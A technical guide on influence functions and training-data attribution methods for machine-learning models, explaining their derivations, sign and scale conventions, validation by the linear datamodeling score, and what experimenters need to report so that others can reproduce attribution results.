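# Reporting influence-function and training-data attribution experiments so that others can reproduce them

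## Influence functions and what it means to reproduce a result

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a chosen behaviour of a trained model. A researcher may want to know which documents led a language model to a certain answer, or which mislabelled photographs made an image classifier confuse two animals. The field usually defines this contribution counterfactually, as how the behaviour would change if the example had been missing from the training data or had counted for more or less. Retraining without the example measures the effect of removing it directly, but doing this for every example in a large dataset would take a separate training run for each. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) divide the practical methods into those that retrain the model on different subsets of the data and those that estimate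 the effect from gradients, which are vectors showing how a quantity changes with each model parameter. Influence functions are the best-known family of gradient-based methods.

Statisticians developed influence functions to study how far a single observation can shift a fitted model. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought them into deep learning. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the paper's predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes after actual retraining. Later work has replaced most parts of the computation, so the paper is no longer a guide to current practice. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied a revised version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

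### From the question to the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss J(θ) over N training examples. The target sample, such as a test sentence, is the example on which we want to explain the model's behaviour. The measurement function f(θ) expresses that behaviour as one number, such as the loss on the sentence.

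Now give one training example, z_m, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become a function of that weight:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for dθ*/dε and applying the chain rule to f yields the influence formula:

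$$\left.\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

Removing z_m corresponds to setting ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is 1/N times the same product without the minus sign. The rightmost factor in the product is the gradient of the loss on z_m with respect to the parameters. The inverse Hessian scales this gradient up in directions where the training loss has low curvature and down where it has high curvature, which gives the predicted shift in the parameters. The gradient of the measurement function then converts that shift into a change in behaviour.

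For a simple example, suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss ½(θ − z)², and the measurement is θ itself. Then θ* is the mean of the observations, 4, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change θ* by (4 − 10)/4 = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of the remaining three observations is 2. The error is large because the formula is a first-order estimate and removing one of four observations is a large step. With a thousand observations, the predicted and actual changes would differ by about 0.1%.

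Neural networks break the assumptions behind this derivation. It requires a unique minimum that training actually reaches. As Grosse and colleagues explain, a large network can have many equally good minima, in which case H may have no inverse, and developers usually stop training before convergence, where H may have negative eigenvalues. Their remedy has two parts. They replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues, and they add a positive number λ, the damping, to its diagonal:

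$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s)$$

The parameters θ^s are those of a checkpoint, the model state saved at whatever point training stopped. Zhu and Cangelosi's review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the same damped form, although papers differ in the sign and scale of the scores they report.

The remedy also changes what the formula measures. The damped formula describes how the parameters would respond if the model were adjusted to z_m with a penalty for moving away from θ^s, both in its parameters and in its outputs. Damping sets the strength of the penalty on the parameters, so two values of λ correspond to two slightly different counterfactuals, neither of which is plain retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this penalised problem and left open how well it captures what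 training would do. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers a more favourable reading by deriving influence functions as a limit of differentiating through a long training run, without requiring the loss to be convex.

### The main methods

G has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody forms it in full for a large network. For each target sample, researchers instead compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which is the damped inverse applied to the gradient of the measurement function. They reuse this product across the training set, taking its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Computing the product takes the most computation, and most methods differ in how they do it or avoid it.

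Conjugate gradient recasts the inversion as the minimisation of a quadratic function and approaches the answer step by step. Each step passes over all the training data, which makes the method slow on large datasets. LiSSA uses small random batches instead. Starting from the gradient v, it repeats the update

$$r_j = v+\left(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\right)r_{j-1}$$

where G̃ is the curvature measured on one batch and α is a scaling constant; after enough repeats, αr_j approximates the wanted vector, and stopping early leaves solver error. Koh and Liang averaged ten repeats of 5,000 steps in their digit experiment.

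EK-FAC avoids this iteration. It treats layers as independent and approximates each layer's block of G by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then refits the eigenvalues of this approximation to data. Damping adds λ to each eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which uses no curvature matrix. TracIn takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the target sample's gradient at several checkpoints, weights each product by the learning rate, and adds them up. The sum estimates how much the example reduced the target's loss during training, which is different from the effect of removing the example. If a dataset holds two copies of an influential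 example, deleting one may change nothing, but TracIn assigns influence to both.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients with a random projection and approximates the network with a simpler model, so that attribution reduces to the well-understood case of logistic regression. It uses a handful of trained models, while retraining-based methods can need thousands.

Unrolled differentiation treats training as a chain of updates and differentiates the final measurement through all of them with respect to the example's weight, so it does not assume that training reached a minimum. A naive implementation requires every intermediate state of the model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SOURCE, a method that divides the run into segments and assumes that gradients and curvature keep the same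 distribution within each. With this assumption, six checkpoints were enough in the paper's experiments. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly for one training run with its initial parameters and data order fixed.

### The linear datamodeling score

To compare such methods the field needs a test against real retraining. The usual one is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed. A researcher draws m random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training set, each with the same share of the examples, trains a model on each subset and records the measurement on the target sample z. The attribution method supplies a prediction for each subset: the sum of the influence scores τ(z)_i of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

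$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\left(\{f(z;\theta^*(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}\tau(z)_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\right)$$

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only rankings. A value of 1 means the method ranked the subsets exactly as retraining did, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A method whose predicted changes are all ten times too large can therefore still score 1. Papers normally report the average ρ over many target samples.

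The abbreviation also refers to more than one experiment. Bae and colleagues test predictions about a training procedure by retraining on each subset several times with different random choices and averaging the outcomes. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the random choices fixed, so their experiment tests predictions about one particular model.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, using the same set-up for each. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, and used 50 target samples and 400 retrained models. The mean LDS was 0.983 for MAGIC, 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar, an influence method that normalises and compresses gradients. MAGIC scored highest, but it requires control of the training run. If a model's developer published only the final checkpoint, MAGIC can attribute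 later fine-tuning but not the training that produced the checkpoint.

An exact derivative also does not guarantee a good prediction. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a whole training run of 30,518 steps on an 86-million-parameter model, and numerical overflow left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. Clipping the backward computation made the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another, close to chance. For a related class of first-order methods that follow the training path, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies learning rate and path length as the two factors that govern the algorithm's own error.

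### The steps of an experiment

Most attribution experiments follow the same order:

1. Train a model, or obtain one that somebody else trained.
2. Choose the checkpoint at which to compute gradients and curvature.
3. Choose the target samples and the measurement function.
4. Solve for the inverse-Hessian-vector product, with a given curvature approximation and damping.
5. Score each training example against each target sample.
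6. Combine the scores over tokens, target samples, checkpoints or runs according to an aggregation rule.
7. Validate the result, usually against retrained models.

TracIn has no step 4, and MAGIC merges the training, solving and scoring into one computation. Otherwise, each choice affects every later step, and readers can learn very little about these choices from a published ranking of "most influential examples". The field's notation omits them too. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the model architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and the random seed can all change an example's influence significantly, but they leave all of these out of their symbol for influence to keep it readable. Bergson saves the output of every step to disk by default, so a second team can look for the step where two runs first differ.

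### Three aims of reproduction

Researchers use "reproduce" to mean several things. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the computing society ACM, reserves "results reproduced" for an independent group that obtains the same result with the original team's code and data, and "results replicated" for a group that builds its materials independently. ACM swapped the two terms that year, so an older badge can mislead. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) adopts a scheme based on whether the outcome itself, the analysis of it, or only the interpretation must agree. General checklists exist, such as the conference questions on reproducibility that accompany the attribution paper *LoRIF* (2026) and the ten-item list for explaining a model's inputs in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), but training-data attribution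 appears to have no adopted reporting standard of its own.

It helps to separate three aims in attribution: getting the same numbers from the same files, reaching the same conclusion from a fresh run, and comparing two studies fairly. This division is inferred from the general definitions and the attribution results below, and no standards body has issued it.

To get the same numbers from the same files, a second team mainly needs a complete record. That record includes the checkpoint, training data, target samples, code, every pipeline setting and the estimator seed, which fixes random steps inside the attribution method, such as LiSSA's choice of batches. Matching numbers show that the record is complete and the computation is repeatable. They are not evidence that the scores predict anything, because a faulty program run twice on the same files will usually give the same faulty answer.

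A fresh run starts from a new training seed, which changes the initial parameters and the order of the data, and so produces a different model. Ilyas and Engstrom make the consequence precise. Let f̂ be the predicted behaviour after some change to the data, let f be the behaviour of a model actually trained on the changed data, and average over training randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f-f)^2\right]=\left(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2+\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\right]$$

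A better attribution method can reduce the squared gap between f̂ and the average outcome, but no method can reduce the remaining term, the variation among models trained on identical data. Fixing every random choice removes that variation, which allows MAGIC to predict one specific model so closely. The resulting claim applies only to that model. A claim about how the data affects models in general needs several training runs and a report of how much they differ. Reporting only their average may not be enough. In a small regression example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more with one another.

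The arithmetic study by Lee and colleagues shows that a result can be repeatable from its files and still fail in a fresh run. They released their code, checkpoints and scores, and could repeat a full training run bit for bit. Their scores for individual blocks of 512 tokens also passed the retraining test over stretches of 100 training steps in a model with 152 million parameters, with a median LDS between 0.86 and 0.99. But when they scored the same blocks under a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to +0.09). The broader finding about which kinds of data mattered most did hold across these changes. Worked examples and bare arithmetic facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks at more than twice their share of the corpus.

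Two studies can be compared fairly only if any difference in their results comes from the methods and not from unreported settings. When Quirke and colleagues rebuilt Ilyas and Engstrom's GPT-2 experiment, they had to choose a batch size, 64, because the original paper did not specify one. Their score for MAGIC was close to the original, so the omission did little harm in this case, but a reader could not have known that in advance.

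In other cases, an untuned setting has led to a wrong conclusion about a method. TRAK's LDS seemed to fall as the dimension of its random projection increased, even though a larger projection preserves more of the gradient. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, traced the fall to damping that was too weak for the larger projection. Once they tuned the damping, the larger projection did better. Two studies that reported projection size but not damping could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether larger projections help TRAK, even if both had calculated correctly.

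Two studies can each report stable attributions and still differ from each other if they use different methods. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of models for tabular data to their synthetic training tasks, reports stability scores across seeds and checkpoints of 0.85 for influence functions and 0.80 for TracIn. The two methods can still attribute the same behaviour to different tasks, because they measure different kinds of influence.

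## Stating exactly what the score estimates

Two papers can agree completely about a training example and still print different numbers for it. Suppose a model has N = 50,000 training examples, the measurement function f is the loss on a target sample, and for the training example z_m the product at the centre of the influence formula comes to

$$\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta)=+3.0$$

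In the paper that introduced SOURCE, Bae and colleagues define the influence score as this product, so their score is +3.0. Koh and Liang define it as the rate at which the loss changes when z_m gains weight, which adds a minus sign and gives −3.0. An author who wants to predict the effect of deleting z_m divides the product by N and reports a loss increase of 0.00006. All three numbers express the same prediction, that the model would do very slightly worse on the target sample if it were trained without z_m.

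The score's meaning reverses if we replace the loss with a margin, a number that grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. If the product is again +3.0, deleting z_m would raise the margin, so z_m is now a harmful example rather than a helpful one. A reader can tell these cases apart only if the author gives the formula with its sign, any factor of 1/N and the measurement function, and says whether the score refers to removing the example or adding weight to it.

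### Sign and scale

The symbol ε alone doesn't establish the sign convention, because papers define it differently in the training loss. In Koh and Liang's form, which the earlier derivation followed, removal is ε = −1/N. The SOURCE paper adds ε/N times the loss on z_m, so removal is ε = −1. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) subtracts ε times that loss, so removal is ε = 1/N. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the ASTRA solver, subtracts ε/N times the loss, so removal is ε = 1.

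In a first-order estimate, adding an example and removing it have equal and opposite effects, as Grosse and colleagues point out, but the effects of actual retraining are not symmetric. In the earlier one-parameter model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, deleting the 10 lowered the fitted value by 2, from 4 to 2, but adding a second 10 would raise it by only 1.2, to 5.2. Researchers who test scores by adding data therefore measure a different effect from those who remove data, even when their scores differ only in sign.

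The factor 1/N does not affect the ranking within one training set, and authors often drop it. The SOURCE and ASTRA papers both include it in their derivations but omit it from the final score. It matters when comparing scores across training sets or interpreting their magnitude, since a score of +3.0 without the factor means a loss increase of 0.00006 with 50,000 examples and 0.0006 with 5,000. The curvature matrix can also include the factor. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, write the training loss as a sum over examples instead of an average. This makes the Hessian N times larger and its inverse N times smaller, so the score in the 50,000-example case is already 0.00006. It also changes the effect of damping, since λ = 0.01 with a summed loss is equivalent to λ = 0.01/N with an averaged loss.

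TracIn scores use another scale. Garima and colleagues divide by the batch size in their minibatch definition but not in the version that uses saved checkpoints. They also found that weighting all checkpoints equally, instead of by learning rate, worked about as well for finding mislabelled images. Some users will therefore leave out the learning rate, which changes the size of every score.

### The measurement function

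For a classifier, authors commonly measure the loss, a logit (the raw score for a class before the network converts scores into probabilities), a margin or the log-odds. In their hyperparameter study, Wang and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class,

$$f=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=e^{-L}$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Differentiating gives ∇f = −∇L/(1 − p). In the example above, the product of +3.0 for the loss becomes −6 for the log-odds if p is 0.5, and −300 if p is 0.99. For a single target sample this reverses the ranking and stretches it. Across several target samples it also changes how much each one counts, because the confident ones receive far larger scores, and an average over them can put different training examples at the top.

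A training example can change the correct class's logit without changing the loss. If it raises the logits of all classes by the same amount, the correct class's probability stays the same, and so does the loss.

"Margin" needs a formula as well. The ASTRA paper uses a "correct-class margin" and cites Park and colleagues for it, while the hyperparameter study cites the same paper for the log-odds formula. Other researchers use "margin" for the correct class's logit minus the largest of the other logits. The ASTRA paper switches to absolute error for regression tasks but keeps the same score formula, so a positive score means an example is harmful in the classification experiments and helpful in the regression experiments.

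Verbal labels do not remove the ambiguity. Garima and colleagues call examples that reduce the target's loss "proponents" and examples that increase it "opponents". They note that another method, which explains the prediction score rather than the loss, uses the labels "excitatory" and "inhibitory". The two pairs of labels match only when the model classifies the target correctly. If the model is wrong, an example that strengthens its prediction is excitatory but also an opponent.

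In the table, C stands for each paper's curvature matrix, including damping where the paper's formula has it.

| Paper | Score as printed | Measurement f | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | −∇fᵀC⁻¹∇L | Loss | Extra weight raises the loss: harmful |
| Garima and colleagues (TracIn) | Sum of learning rate × ∇f·∇L | Loss | Training on the example lowered the loss: helpful |
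| Grosse and colleagues | −∇fᵀC⁻¹∇L | Log-probability of a completion | Extra weight raises the probability: helpful |
| Bae and colleagues (SOURCE) | ∇fᵀC⁻¹∇L | Loss, margin or log-probability | Removal raises f: helpful for loss, harmful for the others |
| Wang and colleagues (ASTRA) | ∇fᵀC⁻¹∇L | Margin or absolute error | Removal raises f: harmful for margin, helpful for error |

A printed formula may still differ from the computation. Grosse and colleagues define influence with a minus sign but omit it when they list the computing steps a few lines later. Following those steps literally would rank the most harmful sequences first. In the hyperparameter study, the formulas for influence functions and TracIn both use the log-odds, but only the influence-function formula has a minus sign, so positive scores have opposite meanings.

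Signs can also go wrong in the LDS. It adds up the scores of the examples kept in each subset, so it needs scores that are positive when an example's presence raises the measurement. Removal scores have the opposite sign. In the four-number model, the products for 1, 2, 3 and 10 are 3, 2, 1 and −6. Keeping 1, 2 and 3 gives the highest sum, 6, but the lowest fitted value, 2, while keeping 2, 3 and 10 gives the lowest sum, −3, but the highest fitted value, 5. Across all four subsets of three numbers, the ranking is exactly reversed, so the LDS is −1 even though the method ordered every case correctly. The SOURCE and ASTRA papers both define scores by removal, print this form of the LDS and report positive results, so their experiments must include a sign change that the formulas omit.

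If scores are released without a stated sign convention, a reader can often recover it by using a training example as its own target sample. When the measurement is the loss and C is a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, the product ∇LᵀC⁻¹∇L is never negative, so negative self-scores indicate the added-weight convention. If two teams' scores for the same model differ by a constant factor of N, one team has probably dropped the 1/N. If the factor changes from one target sample to the next, the teams have probably used different measurement functions.

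### The counterfactual behind the score

Even with these conventions settled, "the effect of removing z_m" can refer to several experiments. The most familiar is retraining from scratch without the example. It is the natural standard for questions about contribution, such as whether the model learned a fact from a document, because it includes all of the example's effects during training. However, removing one example from a large dataset usually has a tiny effect, which random variation between runs can hide. "From scratch" is also ambiguous. In the 2022 study, Bae and colleagues restarted each run from the original initial parameters, whereas the SOURCE paper averages over new random choices. An author who claims this counterfactual should say which applies.

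Koh and Liang used a different experiment for their convolutional image classifier. They deleted each of the 100 most influential training points in turn and continued training from the final parameters for 30,000 steps. The argument for continuing from those parameters is that the influence formula is a local estimate around them, while a fresh run may settle in another minimum. But if the original training stopped early, part of the measured change comes from the additional training. A paper that uses this method therefore needs to report the number of steps, the optimiser settings and any correction for the additional training.

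### The proximal Bregman response function

The penalised problem behind the damped formula, in which the model has to stay close to its current state, comes from Bae, Ng and colleagues. They call its solution, as a function of ε, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the added-weight notation it is

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\varepsilon L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

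with ε = −1/N for removal. D_i is a Bregman divergence. If ℓ_i is the loss on example i as a function of the network's output y, and y^s is the current output, then

$$D_i=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

This term is the gap between the loss and its linear approximation at the current output, y^s. When the loss is convex in the output, the gap is never negative and is zero at y^s, so the current parameters are already optimal when ε = 0, even if training stopped early. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising this term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels.

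The paper gets from retraining to a practical influence score in five steps, each of which adds a possible discrepancy:

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the final parameters instead of the initial ones.
2. The proximity gap comes from the damping term.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman term. The objective is now the PBRF.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing the PBRF with its first-order estimate.
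5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

Bae and colleagues treat the three gaps as changes in what is being estimated, and only the linearisation and solver errors as errors in the estimate. To measure all five discrepancies, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the networks' outputs after each step. All five were small for regularised logistic regression. For neural networks, the gaps were larger than the two errors, in most cases by at least a factor of ten. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

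They also compared predicted changes in test loss on handwritten digits. For a simple fully connected network, the scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the final parameters and 0.98 with the PBRF. For the deeper ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty deletions are too few to put much weight on the individual figures, but the scores matched the PBRF far better than either kind of retraining in all five networks. The results also depend on the type of correlation. For the small image network LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, but the rank correlation was only 0.52.

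The paper concludes that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one researchers had assumed, and that this estimate is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. Later work adopts this interpretation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence on the PBRF. That exactness applies only to the derivative at ε = 0, so predicting the effect of a full deletion still involves linearisation error, which rose sharply in the 2022 experiments as Bae and colleagues removed more examples.

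A larger λ reduces the linearisation and solver errors, so the scores agree better with the PBRF, but it also moves the PBRF further from the result of retraining. Authors can therefore report closer agreement by raising λ, which makes the PBRF easier to match. Wei and colleagues also object that the Bregman objective is non-standard and tailored to resemble influence functions. Anyone who claims that their scores estimate the PBRF should give λ, the curvature matrix and the checkpoint, and should not present agreement with the PBRF as evidence of agreement with retraining.

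Testing whether scores predict the effect of retraining requires retrained models, and some of the results are favourable. In the ASTRA experiments, Wang and colleagues retrained models on random halves of the data, and influence functions reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging scores from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. Removing half the data changes a model much more than removing one example, so the effect is easier to separate from random variation. Scores that correlate poorly with the effects of single deletions may still usefully predict the effects of removing large groups.

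### Further training of the final model

Wei and colleagues begin with what the researcher can access. Someone who downloads a published model often cannot rerun its training or inspect earlier checkpoints, and so has no direct way to measure what an example contributed. They argue that the researcher can still ask how sensitive the finished model is to that example. To measure this, they continue training from the final parameters θ^f, once on the full dataset 𝒟 and once without example i, and average the difference over random choices ξ such as the data order:

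$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[f\!\left(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal D_{-i},\xi)\right)-f\!\left(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal D,\xi)\right)\right]$$

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters during further training. Subtracting the full-data run removes the effect of training longer, and the objective remains the ordinary training loss. This correction left a bias on some datasets, so in their main experiments Wei and colleagues subtracted the average result over the leave-one-out runs instead. They averaged over 100 seeds, although 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit.

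Wei and colleagues' comparison covered tabular, image and text data, with 50 or 100 left-out examples per dataset. Agreement with further training was much lower on the image and text datasets than on the tabular ones. A plain dot product of gradients often agreed well at first, but less so as training continued. Influence functions agreed more steadily but never reached the dot product's peak. The choice of method can therefore depend on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues do not settle how long it should last. An author who uses further training as the standard has to report the optimiser, the number of steps or epochs, the seeds and the correction.

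These standards can give very different values in the four-number model. Suppose training stopped at 3 instead of reaching 4, and we want the effect of removing the 10. Retraining to convergence without the 10 ends at 2 from either starting point, a change of −1 from the checkpoint. Further training to convergence ends at 2 without the 10 and at 4 with it, a difference of −2. The PBRF gives −2.33 if the damping is close to zero. The influence formula gives (3 − 10)/4 = −1.75, and its error depends on which of the other three values it is supposed to match.

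No published standard prescribes how to state what a score estimates, but the ambiguities above suggest what the statement needs to contain. For the case with 50,000 training examples, it could read: "Scores are ∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L, where f is the cross-entropy loss on the target sample and the training loss is an average over examples. A positive score means that removing the training example raises f, and dividing the score by N = 50,000 gives the predicted change in f. The scores estimate the proximal Bregman response at the final checkpoint with λ = 0.001. We have not tested them against retraining."

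## Identifying the model, the checkpoint and the training data

The statement above refers to "the final checkpoint" and to 50,000 training examples, but a reader may not know which files those are. Developers sometimes replace a model's weights, they save many checkpoints from one run, and two teams can split the same documents into different training examples.

One such replacement happened with Pythia, a family of open language models. Attribution researchers often use Pythia because its training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. According to *Pythia* (2023), the developers overwrote their preliminary models on March 31, 2023, with retrained versions that used slightly different hyperparameters. They also renamed the models so that the sizes in the names include the embedding layers. The old weights are still available separately. If a paper from that spring gives only a model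 name, a second team may download the wrong weights and get plausible scores that do not match the paper's.

### Fixing the weights

A revision identifier, such as a commit in a model repository, shows readers where to find the right version of a file, and a content hash lets them check that they downloaded the same file. SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, and changing even one byte produces a different string. The same weights saved in another format also have a different hash, so the record should include the file format.

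The tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens that the model processes, needs its own revision identifier. If a later version splits a word differently or stops adding a marker at the start of a text, the model's loss is computed on different tokens, so the gradients change even though the weights are identical. This follows from how the loss is computed, but attribution researchers do not appear to have measured how large the effect is.

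Many researchers fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training an adapter (most commonly LoRA), which is a small set of added matrices. The resulting model consists of at least two files, and each needs a hash. The author should also say whether the gradients cover only the adapter or the original weights as well.

More generally, a record has to list the layers that the method scored. If the curvature matrix C treats layers as independent, the influence product is a sum over layers l:

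$$\nabla f^\top C^{-1}\nabla L=\sum_{l}\nabla_l f^\top C_l^{-1}\nabla_l L$$

Leaving out a layer removes its term. Researchers often leave layers out to save memory. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used only the last layer when they inverted the Hessian explicitly in their hyperparameter study.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested how much the choice of layers matters. They added mislabelled examples to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned four models and scored the training examples separately with each group of layers. They then removed the 30% of examples that scored worst and retrained, using ten seeds for each configuration. For Mistral 7B, filtering with the best layers gave 10–15% better accuracy than filtering with the worst, which was usually the classification head. Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only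 weakly.

No choice of layers worked for every model. Late attention layers did best in RoBERTa-Large, and early or middle ones in Qwen-2.5 and Mistral 7B. In Llama-3.2 1B, no group of layers did better than removing examples at random. These experiments test the detection of bad labels, which is easier than predicting the result of retraining, but they show that two teams using the same weights and method can rank the data differently if they choose different layers.

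The report should also state the numerical precision of the stored weights and of the gradient computation. In *Pre-carved Niches*, a study of which neurons a task uses rather than which training examples mattered, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model once in 16-bit and once in 32-bit precision. The first sharp change in their measure came at steps 23–25 in the 16-bit run and at steps 18–19 in the 32-bit run, but they could not say whether precision caused the difference because they could not confirm that the two runs had the same seed, learning-rate schedule and batch size.

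Some methods also need the optimizer's state. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, called the second moment. Unlike an ordinary influence function at a single checkpoint, a method that reconstructs the actual training updates uses this average. For example, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reconstructs a Pythia update from 1,024 sequences and estimates the second moment from 256 others. Other researchers ignore the optimizer's history and calculate as if the developers had used plain gradient descent. An author should say whether the optimizer state came from a saved file, an estimate or a simplifying assumption.

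### Which checkpoint

Wang and colleagues found that the end of training is not always the best point to compute scores, even though the influence formula assumes a model at its minimum. They varied the training epoch of the scored model and calculated the LDS with 50 retrained models. Epoch 5 gave the best result for a small fully connected network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The same epoch did poorly for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-2, a two-class set of photographs. For most of the methods they tested, the epoch was among the settings that affected the LDS most. They call it counterintuitive that more training can lower the LDS, and they do not establish why it does.

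One possible reason is that an example's influence changes as the model learns. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tracks influence through training, first in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight animals and plants. The network learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then one species from another. In the first stage, giving "dog" more weight lowers the loss on "sparrow", since both are animals. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, the same change raises the loss on "sparrow". The influence peaks as the network begins to learn each new distinction.

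They measured this with a Bayesian influence function, which needs no inverse Hessian. It takes noisy training steps around a checkpoint and records whether the losses on two samples rise and fall together. They chose the settings that best matched retraining, so the close agreement between the influence function and retraining is less impressive. But the change of sign also appeared when they retrained the network without "dog" and compared the losses over time, and classical damped influence functions showed similar trends.

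In another test, they removed "dog" for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to the learning of "cat", while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. A claim that "dog" helps or hurts the learning of "cat" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the point in training.

Lee, Smith and colleagues found similar changes in a language model, Pythia-14M. Training on opening brackets at first helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed. Influence among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text grew until about step 30,000 and then fell. The researchers did not check these scores by removing data and retraining, but in a model with three million parameters they quadrupled the weight of repeated-pattern tokens for 500 steps at a time. Doing this from step 4,000 or 5,000 sped up the learning of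 such patterns, while doing it much earlier delayed or disrupted that learning. This supports the claim that timing matters, but it does not validate the individual scores.

Sign changes also complicate methods that add scores over several checkpoints, such as TracIn. A training example that helps early and hurts later can have a total near zero. A reader can't distinguish it from an example that had no effect by looking at the total alone, so the author should list every checkpoint used and its weight in the sum, and keep the separate scores if storage allows.

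A small difference between late checkpoints may do little harm. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score an example by how far its update moves the model towards its final parameters. This is not an influence function, but it also depends on a chosen checkpoint. For Pythia-1.4B, they replaced the final checkpoint, from step 143,000, with earlier ones and compared the rankings:

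| Reference checkpoint | Rank correlation with the original scores |
|---|---|
| Step 140,000 | 0.997 |
| Step 120,000 | 0.566 |
| Step 70,000 | −0.174 |
| Step 30,000 | −0.554 |

The negative values are partly due to how the measure is defined. Four of the five training intervals that Nishida and colleagues scored came after step 30,000, when updates would tend to move the model away from its state at that step. The table is a reason for caution about this measure, but it does not show how much influence functions would change between the same checkpoints.

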